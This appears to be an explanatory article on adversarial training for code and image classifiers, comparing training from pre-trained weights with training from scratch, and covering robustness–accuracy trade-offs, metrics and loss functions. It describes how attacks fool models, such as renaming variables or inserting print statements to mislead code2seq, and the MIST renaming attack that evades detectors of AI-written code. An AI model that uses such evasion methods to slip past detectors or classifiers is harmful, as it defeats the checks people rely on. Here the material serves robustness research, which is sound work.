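# Adversarial training from a pre-trained model or from scratch: effects on robustness and accuracy

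## Adversarial examples, pre-training and the two code tasks

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. The developer alters training inputs so that the network gets them wrong, then trains it to give the right answers anyway. This works up to a point, but it often makes the network less accurate on unaltered inputs. How much accuracy it loses may depend on where training begins. Some developers start with random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Others start with a network that has already been trained on something. Nearly everyone calls such a network "pre-trained", but what it has learned differs a lot from one study to the next.

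Researchers have compared adversarial training from a pre-trained model and from scratch in most detail for image classifiers. The same choice arises for models of source code, with some added complications. Studies of these models often use two tasks, summarising code and identifying its author.

### Altered images and altered programs

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. To make it label a cat as a dog, an attacker can slightly raise some of these numbers and lower others. The perturbation budget, ε, caps the change. For small colour images, a common cap is 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person will hardly notice. Because the classifier's output varies smoothly with its input, the attacker can compute a gradient, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that raises the model's error fastest. The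 attacker changes the image slightly in that direction and repeats. The result is an adversarial example if the model now gets it wrong and the correct answer has not changed. If the model still gets it right, the altered image is only a perturbed example.

Source code cannot be changed in arbitrarily small steps, because a program consists of discrete symbols. An attacker can only keep a variable name such as `count` or replace it with another, and a careless replacement produces a program that does not compile or does something else. A person reading the code can also see the replacement. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Security of Language Models for Code*, still describe adversarial examples as typically imperceptible to humans, which fits images better than programs. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, argue that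 code has no counterpart to an imperceptible change, and they instead require the altered program to behave as the original did.

An edit that meets this condition is a semantics-preserving transformation. The attacker may rename a variable, insert dead code (statements that have no effect on the result), or restructure a statement, such as by turning a for loop into a while loop. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count edits instead of using ε, so a "k-adversary" may apply k transformations in a row. This is coarser than a limit on pixel changes, since renaming one rarely used variable and wrapping a whole method in new code each count as one edit. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) found in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* that the edits that changed more of the code fooled their models most often.

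Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a short Java method that takes an object called `target` and returns the index of the first element equal to it in a collection, or −1 if there is none. The model code2seq, which predicts a method's name from its body, correctly predicts `indexOfTarget`. The attacker then adds two logging lines, one that prints "Begin search" at the start and one that prints "Found" at a match. The method still returns the same values, but code2seq now predicts `search`.

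A human programmer might accept the new guess, but it shares no words with the correct name, so a score that counts matching words falls to zero. The word "search" also appears in the inserted line, which suggests, as far as one example can, that the model relies more on stray words in the code than on what the loop does. The altered method now writes to the console, so its behaviour is unchanged only if log output is ignored.

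Ramakrishnan and colleagues also measured how much damage such edits do on average. They trained a code2seq model in the ordinary way and tested it against eight transformations, one at a time. Most of these require the attacker to choose a detail, such as the new variable name or the text of the print statement. The attacker chose at random in one condition and searched for the most damaging choice in the other. The table gives the fall in F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of the predicted name match those of the true one. The model scored 41.4 on unaltered code.

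| Transformation | Fall in F1, random filling | Fall in F1, searched filling |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a print statement | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap code in a try/catch block | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Add dead code | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename a field | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Replace true or false with an equivalent expression | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a while loop | 0.4 | 0.4 |

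Renaming a local variable at random did not reduce the model's performance, but renaming it to a carefully chosen word reduced it by 2.5 points. A model can therefore handle randomly perturbed examples well and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones.

The search for a harmful word uses the gradient, as image attacks do. The attacker first puts a placeholder in the program where the word will go. The model represents each vocabulary word as a long list of zeros with a single one at that word's position. The attacker treats the entries of this list as if they could take any value, moves them one step in the direction that raises the error, and then inserts the real word whose entry is now largest. This finds only an approximate worst case. An exact search is infeasible for most programs, because with a vocabulary of several thousand words, a function with n arguments has several thousand to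 the power n possible renamings.

### Naming a method and naming its author

Code summarisation means producing a short natural-language description of a piece of code. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, study models that write whole comments. In research that follows *code2seq*, the summary is often just the method's name. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) justify this choice in *code2seq* by arguing that method names in open-source Java projects tend to be brief and exact. Their model outputs the name in pieces, so the correct output for `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` is the sequence "set max connections per server". The average name has about three pieces.

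code2seq receives paths through a method's abstract syntax tree, which a parser builds from the code. The tree's inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and declarations, and its leaves hold names and values. Each path connects two leaves, and code2seq receives 200 paths, randomly redrawn at every training iteration. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, condenses the nodes along each path into a vector, and a further layer combines this with vectors for the names at the two ends. The average of the 200 results sets the starting state of a decoder, which then produces the method's name word by word and gives the paths different weights for each word.

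Alon and colleagues chose paths because they depend less on surface form than a string of tokens does. Two methods that count the occurrences of a character, one with a for loop and the other with a do-while loop, have paths that differ in a single node. This should help against restructured statements, and unrolling a loop lowered code2seq's score by only 0.4 points. But a plain token-by-token model in the same experiment lost nothing, so the paths may explain little of that result. The paths protect less against new names and new lines, since every path ends in names or values and an inserted statement adds new leaves.

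The second task, authorship attribution, is to pick out a program's author from a list of known candidates, using stylistic features such as layout, naming habits and preferred constructs. Investigators can use it to trace malware or settle a charge of plagiarism. It can also expose people who contribute to software anonymously, so an "attacker" who disguises a program may have good reasons.

Semantics-preserving transformations affect authorship attribution more than summarisation. Renaming variables does not change what a method does or what it should be called, but it does remove evidence of the author's naming habits. Researchers still treat the original author as the correct answer, even though the attacker has altered the evidence of authorship.

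*Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification* (Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attribution network that later studies of adversarial training use alongside code2seq. The network takes a list of roughly 2,500 numbers as input instead of a syntax tree. Each number is the TF-IDF weight of a term, a run of one to three words from the code, and is high if the term is frequent in the file and rare across the whole collection. For example, the C++ printing command `cout` scores high because only a few contestants in the programming competition behind the data used it. Three recurrent layers and three fully connected layers turn this list into 800 numbers that describe the file's style. The network is trained with an ordinary output layer, but a random forest of 300 decision trees then chooses the author by vote. Abuhamad and colleagues added the forest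 because the network alone reached only 86.2% accuracy with 1,000 programmers. With the forest, the system identified the right author among 8,903 C++ programmers 92.3% of the time, with seven files per programmer.

Abuhamad and colleagues concluded that a programmer could not easily avoid identification by renaming variables, because the terms that best identified authors were mostly keywords of the language. That may be true, but a programmer can also make other changes, such as printing output without `cout`. Chen and colleagues describe later attacks that automatically rewrite code to imitate or conceal coding style, and this network was among those that proved highly vulnerable to them.

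### Four places to start

Adversarial training uses such attacks to train the model. For each batch of training examples, the developer searches for allowed changes that make the current model err, keeps the correct answers unchanged, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs, usually alongside the clean ones. Old alterations become less effective as the weights change, so the developer may have to repeat the search many times. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) defines the method with the same two layers, an inner search for harmful changes and an outer adjustment of the weights. Some versions save computation by generating the altered inputs once and reusing them. Repeating the search is especially slow for code because editing syntax trees requires external program-analysis tools. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided this by preparing the edited programs in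 advance with holes in them, so that only the holes had to be filled during training.

Training from scratch begins with random weights. Both code2seq and Abuhamad's network were trained this way in their original papers. Such a model learns about code only from the data for its one task. If the developer trains it adversarially from the first step, it has to learn the task and resistance to attack at the same time.

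In same-task pre-training, the developer first trains the model on clean data for the target task, then introduces adversarial examples. This does not necessarily require extra data. For example, a code2seq model that already names methods well can serve as the pre-trained model for adversarial training.

General pre-training brings in knowledge from outside the task. CodeBERT, a language model with 125 million parameters (weights), learned from code in six programming languages and the accompanying natural-language text, partly by filling in blanked-out words. To make an authorship model, a developer then fine-tunes CodeBERT by training it further on a smaller set of labelled programs. The counterpart for images is a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Extra data can raise scores considerably. Alon and colleagues' code2seq, starting from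 random weights each time, had an F1 of 43.0 after training on about 700,000 methods and 59.2 after about 16 million, although each score comes from a different test set.

In robust pre-training, pre-training itself uses adversarial examples, so the model already has some resistance to them when training on the target task begins. The standard example is an ImageNet classifier that went through adversarial training. ContraBERT, which Dipongkor and colleagues include in their study, is a borderline example for code. Its developers trained it to give similar internal representations to variants of the same program, with variables renamed, statements reordered or dead code inserted. These variants are perturbed examples rather than adversarial ones, because they were not chosen for fooling the model, so ContraBERT does not quite meet the definition of robust pre-training.

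One model can have more than one of these histories. If a developer fine-tunes CodeBERT on clean programs and then trains it adversarially on the same task, that second stage starts from a model that has had both general and same-task pre-training.

Results that seem to conflict often concern different starting points. Dipongkor and colleagues found six of seven fine-tuned code language models harder to fool than a path-based network trained from scratch. Those language models had general pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning, with no adversarial training. The models also differed in architecture and size, so the starting weights may not explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues summarise a 2023 study in which Li and colleagues compared adversarial training methods on code2seq and Abuhamad's network. The pre-trained models took less time to train but were only about as robust as models trained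 on a plain mixture of clean and adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues do not specify the pre-training, but it was probably on the same task, since both networks normally start from random weights.

The two results need not conflict, even though pre-training appears to improve robustness in the first and mostly to save time in the second. "Pre-training" can refer to different kinds of training, and a model that has been through CodeBERT's training has seen far more data than one that was only trained on its own task with clean inputs first.

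The same confusion is possible with images, where it is harder to spot. Two ImageNet networks can have the same architecture and both be called "ImageNet pre-trained", even if only one was trained with adversarial examples. An experimenter who compares starting from that network with starting from random weights is measuring the robustness the network already had as well as the benefit of having learned from a million photographs.

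## Why robustness can cost accuracy, and how both are measured

Adversarial training may lower accuracy on clean inputs only because current methods are flawed, in which case better methods would prevent the loss. Alternatively, some useful evidence may be easy to tamper with, so a robust classifier has to ignore it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which even the best training could not avoid the loss.

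### A task in which the two goals conflict

The task is to guess a label that is +1 or −1 with equal chances. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 900, each normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. Each weak feature has the right sign only about 54% of the time, but averaging all 900 cancels most of the noise. The average still has a mean of 0.1 times the label, and its standard deviation is only 1/√900, or about 0.033. It has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the wrong label, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time.

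An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 shifts each weak feature by 0.2 away from the label, so its mean becomes −0.1 times the label. The average now almost always has the wrong sign, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

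Combining the two kinds of evidence does not avoid the problem. A clean input with the label −1 can have a strong feature that wrongly indicates +1, while its weak features lean towards −1. An attacked input with the label +1 looks the same if its strong feature is right and the attacker has shifted its weak features towards −1. No classifier can tell these two inputs apart, so none can label both correctly. Inputs like the first make up 5% of clean data, and inputs like the second make up 95% of attacked data. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% at most 19%. This limit comes from the task itself, so more data would not raise it.

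Linear classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain level of usefulness. Ordinary training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the other pixels back raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Variable names may be similarly useful but fragile evidence for a model that summarises code, and coding style may be for a model that identifies a program's author.

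### How the starting weights could matter

The best classifier for this task depends on the data and on what the attacker may do, not on the starting weights. With unlimited data, unlimited training and an optimiser that always found the lowest loss, a pre-trained network and a randomly initialised one would end up equally good. Any effect of the starting weights must therefore come from finite data, finite training or non-convex optimisation, where training can settle in one of many separate low points of the loss.

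Data may be the most important of these, since robustness seems to need more of it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified the attacked training images almost perfectly. On new images, it was about 87% accurate without an attack but only 47% accurate under one, so it had become robust mainly around the images it had seen in training.

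Schmidt and colleagues also proved that such a gap can exist whatever the learning algorithm. They considered two classes of points with d very noisy features, where the class centres are mirror images of each other. A single labelled example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor in the lower bound.

The reason is easiest to see if the one example serves directly as the classifier's weights. Most of that example is noise, but its noise is unrelated to the noise in a new clean input, so over many features the errors largely cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can push each feature in the direction that its weight makes harmful, so that the errors all add up. Averaging more examples removes noise from the weights and leaves the attacker less to exploit.

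If every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and ε is below 1, however, a classifier can round each attacked feature back to its original value, so one example is again enough for robustness. A fixed layer that does something similar sharply reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

If the problem is a shortage of data, general pre-training might help by supplying more. Same-task pre-training on the same examples cannot help in this way. The additional data need not have labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Robust Alignment* that, for Schmidt and colleagues' task, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap. However, those examples come from the task's own distribution, and ImageNet photographs or programs from public repositories usually do not.

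The amount of training data can determine whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST. As they added examples, the adversarially trained models became less accurate than normally trained ones. If pre-training works like additional data, starting from a pre-trained model could improve an adversarially trained model and still widen its gap in clean accuracy with a normally trained one.

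Starting from a pre-trained model can be a disadvantage when training time is limited. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training to adapt image classifiers with ordinary general pre-training to new tasks. Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning began to learn the new task in the first epoch. With adversarial training at ε = 4/255, clean validation accuracy did not pass 5% until about epoch 10 on a set of everyday objects, epoch 25 on car models and after epoch 30 on aircraft. The longer the delay, the worse the final model tended to be, with a correlation above 90%. A longer schedule might have let the slow runs catch up, so some of the apparent disadvantage may come from stopping at 50 epochs. Pre-training can also save time, as it did for the code models in Li and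 colleagues' 2023 comparison.

The last possible influence is non-convex optimisation. Training moves the weights downhill on the loss from their starting values. For a linear classifier with a standard convex loss, every downhill path leads to the same minimum loss. A deep network has many low points, and two runs may settle in different ones. Ngnawé and colleagues adapted the same pre-trained network to the car task twice, once with the full budget throughout and once with a budget that rose gradually from zero (Epsilon-Scheduling). The second run settled at weights with a lower loss on clean images and a comparable adversarial loss. Both runs began at the same weights, so this is direct evidence only about the path. But if changing the path can alter the outcome, changing the starting weights probably can too.

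Different low points may also have different weaknesses. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) took adversarial examples that fooled one network and tested them on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. If the other four also changed their predictions, the attack had altered evidence that all the networks used, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task. If they did not, the attack had exploited a blind spot specific to the first network's weights. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a sizeable share of successful attacks exploited blind spots when only small changes to the image were allowed, while larger attacks mostly altered shared evidence. Adversarial training gave some protection against both kinds of attack.

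Closing a blind spot should not have to reduce clean accuracy, because the network loses no useful evidence. A good starting point could in principle help close blind spots without a trade-off. Crawford and colleagues compared only networks with different random starting weights, so it remains open whether pre-trained networks have fewer blind spots.

### The case that the cost is avoidable

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in real image tasks. They measured how close images of different classes are to each other. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest difference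 was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or very noisy examples.

They then proved that such separation is enough for both accuracy and robustness. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an input by less than r. A classifier can label each input with the class that has the nearest member. An attacked input is still less than r from the original input, which is in the right class, and more than r from every member of any other class. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes, with or without an attack.

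Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet this condition because its two classes overlap. The weak features follow normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The attack in their proof also needs a budget at least twice the mean of a weak feature. Yang and colleagues conclude that the task is a poor guide to image classification, where classes are far apart compared with the budget.

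Their measurements do not quite establish this, because the proof requires every possible input to be well separated and a dataset contains only a finite sample. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would look well separated too, even though the trade-off exists there. With 900 noisy features, two random points almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, and the attacker's budget is only 0.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that perfect accuracy is possible on the full distribution, but they expect very close images from different classes to be too rare to matter. Even if they are right, their ideal classifier depends on where every member of every class lies. Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a realistic amount of data.

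Yang and colleagues' training experiments support the more modest claim that current methods generalise badly. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave 83.5% and 43.5%, but its robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on the training images than on the test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with the composite loss TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

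Wang and colleagues found another avoidable part of the accuracy loss. They identified CIFAR-10 training images so close to the network's decision boundary that a tenth of the usual budget was enough to change the prediction. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, but weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. RAAT, the full method they built on this finding, raised a small network's clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. So some of the accuracy loss comes from how networks are trained, but RAAT recovers only a little of it.

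### Measuring the two properties

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right however an attacker alters them within a stated limit. Researchers can rarely check every allowed change, so they run an attack and count the inputs the model still gets right. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model more often.

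The attack success rate is the share of a model's initially correct predictions that an attack turns into errors. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for CodeGPTSensor, a classifier that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. On Python code, four attacks on the same classifier had success rates of 6.2%, 6.8%, 53.6% and 60.2%, so an attack success rate means little unless the attack is named.

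When both measures come from the same test set, and the attack leaves wrong predictions wrong, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. A useless model can therefore have a low attack success rate. When Ngnawé and colleagues adapted one network at the full budget to recognise car models, it ended with 4.2% clean accuracy and 2.9% robust accuracy, which gives an attack success rate of only 31%. With the gradual schedule, the same network did far better on both measures, reaching 70.0% and 19.3%, but its attack success rate was 72%.

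Often one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher robust accuracy. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported 87.54% clean and 51.76% robust accuracy for RAAT, against 87.49% and 50.96% for standard min-max training. RAAT is better on both, so min-max training is not on the frontier. TRADES, with 85.35% and 51.88%, is on the frontier because its robust accuracy is 0.12 points higher than RAAT's. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.2 points, so TRADES might not be on the frontier if the runs were repeated.

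Robust accuracy at one budget also doesn't show how a model performs under weaker attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues proposed expected robustness, which is the model's mean accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. On a graph of accuracy against budget, it is the area under the curve divided by the target budget. The table compares two of their models, both fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network to classify 120 dog breeds. The attack success rates are calculated from the two rows above them.

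| Measure (%) | Full budget throughout | Budget raised gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.4 | 70.7 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| Attack success rate at ε = 4/255 | 64.6 | 77.8 |
| Expected robustness, ε from 0 to 4/255 | 36.9 | 41.6 |

Neither model beats the other on both clean and robust accuracy, so both would be on the frontier if they were the only two models. If accuracy fell linearly as the budget grew, expected robustness would be halfway between the first two rows, at 38.2% and 43.2%. The actual values are slightly lower, so accuracy falls faster at small budgets than at large ones.

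The gradual schedule has the higher expected robustness, a measure that assumes every budget up to the target is equally likely. A developer who expects attackers always to use the full budget should choose the other model, and one who expects few attacks should give clean accuracy more weight. Edits to code have no single scale like ε, so anyone applying the measure to code would first have to choose one, such as the number of edits.

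### What a fair comparison needs

The clean accuracy lost to adversarial training is the difference between an ordinary model's accuracy and a robust model's, but studies of robust models often leave out the ordinary model's figure. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up the missing figures for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. He compared each classifier with an ordinary model of the same architecture, or a similar one if he found no exact match. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy.

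| Dataset and attack budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Gap, all matches (points) | Gap, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in total (Euclidean) distance | 20 | 91.8 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

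The size of the gap depends on the baseline. On CIFAR-100, it grows to 29.5 points when the baseline is the best ordinary model of any architecture. Even the exact matches are rough, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with their own training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the first row also used additional training data, which may make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. Yang and colleagues trained both the robust and ordinary models themselves and found a gap of 10.3 points on CIFAR-10.

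A study that compares starting points needs a normally trained baseline for each one. Suppose that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy from 90% to 82% when a model starts from random weights, and from 96% to 86% when it starts from pre-trained weights. The pre-trained start gives higher final accuracy but also a larger drop, so the study should report both.

The two models should also have the same architecture, unlike those that Dipongkor and colleagues compared, and should use the same additional techniques. Wang and colleagues noted that many leading methods include such techniques, such as averaging the weights over the course of training, so for one comparison they built their method into a rival's code.

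Both models should see the same examples of the target task. The total amount of data cannot be equal with general pre-training, because the experiment is meant to test the effect of the additional data. A researcher can still test whether pre-training makes better use of that data by giving it, in some other form, to the model that starts from random weights.

Computation is harder to equalise. The seven-step attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used in training adds roughly seven passes through the network to each weight update. An epoch of adversarial training therefore takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one, so matching the number of epochs does not match the computation. Whether to count the computation used in pre-training depends on the question. A developer who downloads CodeBERT does not have to repeat its original training, but one who first trains a code2seq model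 on clean data has to run every epoch. Each starting point may also need its own learning rate and length of training, and the runs should be repeated because small differences are often noise.

An attack used to measure robustness should target the final model. Yin and colleagues further trained CodeGPTSensor on adversarial examples to make CodeGPTSensor+. On altered Java code, the new model's accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 32.5% for the original. But they had chosen the alterations to fool the original model, so a new search against CodeGPTSensor+ might find other changes that fool it. Reusing old examples would be especially problematic when comparing starting points, because examples found by attacking one pre-trained model are little guide to the weaknesses of a model that began from random weights.

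The test should also include attacks that neither model was trained on. Yin and colleagues divided their test data in two. They used one half to make adversarial examples with each of four attacks and trained a separate copy of the classifier on each set. They then tested every copy on successful examples of all four attacks, made from the other half. Accuracy was generally highest when the training and test examples came from the same attack. If only one of the two models has been trained on the test attack, the comparison will favour that model for reasons unrelated to its starting weights.

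The same can happen with images. Wang and colleagues tested networks trained with TRADES and with MART, another adversarial training method. Under a ten-step gradient attack of the kind used in training, MART had higher robust accuracy than TRADES, at 58.5% compared with 57.2%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, TRADES had the higher robust accuracy, at 51.9% compared with 50.9%.

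An attack that wasn't used in training can still closely resemble one that was. Copies of the classifier trained on MIST, Yin and colleagues' own attack, also reached 96.1% accuracy on Python code against another attack, MOAA. Both attacks replace variable names with plausible alternatives and use a genetic algorithm to balance success against the size of the change. A harder test would use a different kind of edit that MIST never makes, such as splitting one function into several.

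## Five methods of adversarial training and their comparison on code models

Developers of code models call several different procedures "adversarial training". *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) sorts these procedures into five methods and compares them on code2seq and Abuhamad's network. It is the only empirical study of adversarial defences in Chen and colleagues' survey, and part of it concerns pre-trained models.

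The methods differ in how the developer finds the altered programs, how the loss combines them with clean ones, and which weights training starts from. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) uses the term "adversarial training" more narrowly, only for methods with a min-max objective, and classifies the others as data augmentation.

### One pair of programs under each method

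Suppose a model has to predict which of two people, Ana and Ben, wrote a program. Ana wrote it, and the model gives her a probability of 0.9. An attacker renames some variables and her probability falls to 0.3, so the model now predicts Ben. The ordinary training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. It is 0.105 for the clean program and 1.204 for the adversarial one.

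The table shows how each method would use this pair. Where a method uses both programs, they count equally.

| Method | Starting weights | Search for adversarial examples | Loss | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing directly | Any | Once, before training | Mean over all programs | 0.655 |
| Composite loss | Any | Once, before training | Weighted sum of a clean and an adversarial term | 0.655 |
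| Adversarial fine-tuning | A model already trained on clean data | Once, against that model | Mean over all programs | 0.655 |
| Min-max | Any | Repeatedly, during training | Adversarial loss only | 1.204 |
| Min-max with composite loss | Any | Repeatedly, during training | Weighted sum of a clean and an adversarial term | 0.655 |

Four of the five methods give the same loss on a single pair, so that loss is a poor guide to which method produces the better model. The weight on each term, the age of the adversarial examples, and where training starts matter more. The loss is higher for min-max training only because the easy clean program no longer brings the average down, so it does not show that the model is worse.

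The starting weights affect what the model learns from the pair. With cross-entropy, each program pushes up the model's score for Ana with a strength of 1 minus the probability it gives her. The probabilities above are plausible for a model already trained on the task, and they give a strength of 0.1 for the clean program and 0.7 for the adversarial one. A network with random weights gives each author a probability of about 0.5, so both programs push with a strength of about 0.5. Training can therefore focus mainly on robustness from the first step if the model is already trained, while a random network still has to learn to tell the authors apart. However, the clean program has little influence on the trained model's weight updates, at least until the model's clean predictions get worse.

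### Fixed sets of adversarial examples

In mixing directly, the developer adds adversarial examples to the clean training set and uses an ordinary training loop to minimise the average cross-entropy over the combined set. Getting the examples is harder, because a network with random weights makes few correct predictions for an attack to overturn. The developer therefore usually attacks a trained model first, then trains a second model on the combined set. The examples exploit the first model's weaknesses, which the second may only partly share.

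Adversarial fine-tuning continues training an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Yin and colleagues used it to turn CodeGPTSensor into CodeGPTSensor+. They started with a detector already trained on clean code for the same task and attacked it with MIST. For each variable name, MIST replaces every occurrence with a placeholder for an unknown word and measures how far the detector's confidence in the correct answer drops. It is most likely to change the names whose replacement causes the largest drops, and it uses CodeT5, a code language model, to generate new names. MIST is a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs, whereas a white-box attack, such as the gradient search that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, also needs the model's weights.

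Yin and colleagues attacked a random tenth of the training programs. For each, they kept the first version that fooled the detector or, if none did, the version that lowered its confidence most. Some of their adversarial examples therefore didn't fool the detector. They then fine-tuned the detector with ordinary cross-entropy on a mixture of 70% clean and 30% altered programs. With this mixture, programs like Ana's would have an average loss of 0.435 instead of 0.655. If each altered program appears once, the mixture is about a third as large as the original training set, so each epoch of fine-tuning is short.

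This explains much of the time that starting from a pre-trained model can save. If the developer must first train a clean model to attack, mixing directly requires two full training runs, while adversarial fine-tuning requires one full run and a short second one. Counting only the second stage would make the saving look even larger. But if the adversarial examples already exist, perhaps from an attack on another model, mixing directly needs only one run and fine-tuning loses much of its advantage.

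Clean programs seem to be an important part of the fine-tuning data. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes an experiment on a generally pre-trained model that finds code matching a written query. Fine-tuning on adversarial data alone cut all three measures of search quality to less than half their original values. Adding batches of ordinary training data kept them high, and the model still became more resistant to a fixed set of attacks. The best proportion varies between models, though *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports a best range of 50% to 70% perturbed programs for large code models.

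### Composite losses and TRADES

A composite loss has separate terms for the clean program x and its altered version x′. The simplest form is a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) · L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), y)

Here f is the model, y the correct answer, L the cross-entropy and λ a number between 0 and 1. The developer makes the altered programs in advance, loads each one with its original, and changes the weights to reduce the sum. RoPGen, a method for authorship attribution, uses a related sum in which the adversarial term covers several parts of the network separately.

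This formula is similar to mixing directly, because the proportions of the two kinds of program in a mixture set their relative weight, as λ does. Yin and colleagues' 30% of altered programs therefore has on average the same effect as λ = 0.3. Unlike mixing, the composite loss keeps the balance fixed in every batch and lets the developer change it without making more examples. But if the two methods use the same programs and the same effective weight, a large difference between their results would be surprising.

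A composite loss can also have a second term that is not a cross-entropy at all. The best-known example for images is TRADES. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives its formula as follows:

L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean input. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered input differ from those for the clean one. It is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's clean probability times the logarithm of the ratio between its clean and altered probabilities. For Ana's program, this is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.794. With β = 2, the total loss is 0.105 + 2 × 0.794, or about 1.69.

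The second term does not depend on the correct answer, so it is zero whenever the model gives the same probabilities for both inputs, even if the model is wrong about both. TRADES therefore needs the first term, but training can still lower the total loss without making the model more accurate. Suppose training lowers Ana's probability on the clean program from 0.9 to 0.6 and leaves it at 0.3 on the altered one. The model makes the same two decisions but is less sure of the right one. The average of the two cross-entropies rises from 0.655 to 0.857, as it should. But the TRADES loss with β = 2 falls from 1.69 to 0.89, because the two predictions are now closer together. With β = 0.2 it rises from 0.26 to 0.55. A large β can therefore favour less confident predictions on clean inputs, which may turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

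The effect of TRADES early in training also depends on the starting weights. A network with random weights gives nearly the same probabilities for both inputs, so the second term starts near zero and the first steps resemble ordinary training. If a model starts with the probabilities in Ana's example, the second term makes up 94% of the initial loss at β = 2. A developer who starts from a clean-trained model might therefore benefit from raising β gradually, although this suggestion is based only on the arithmetic.

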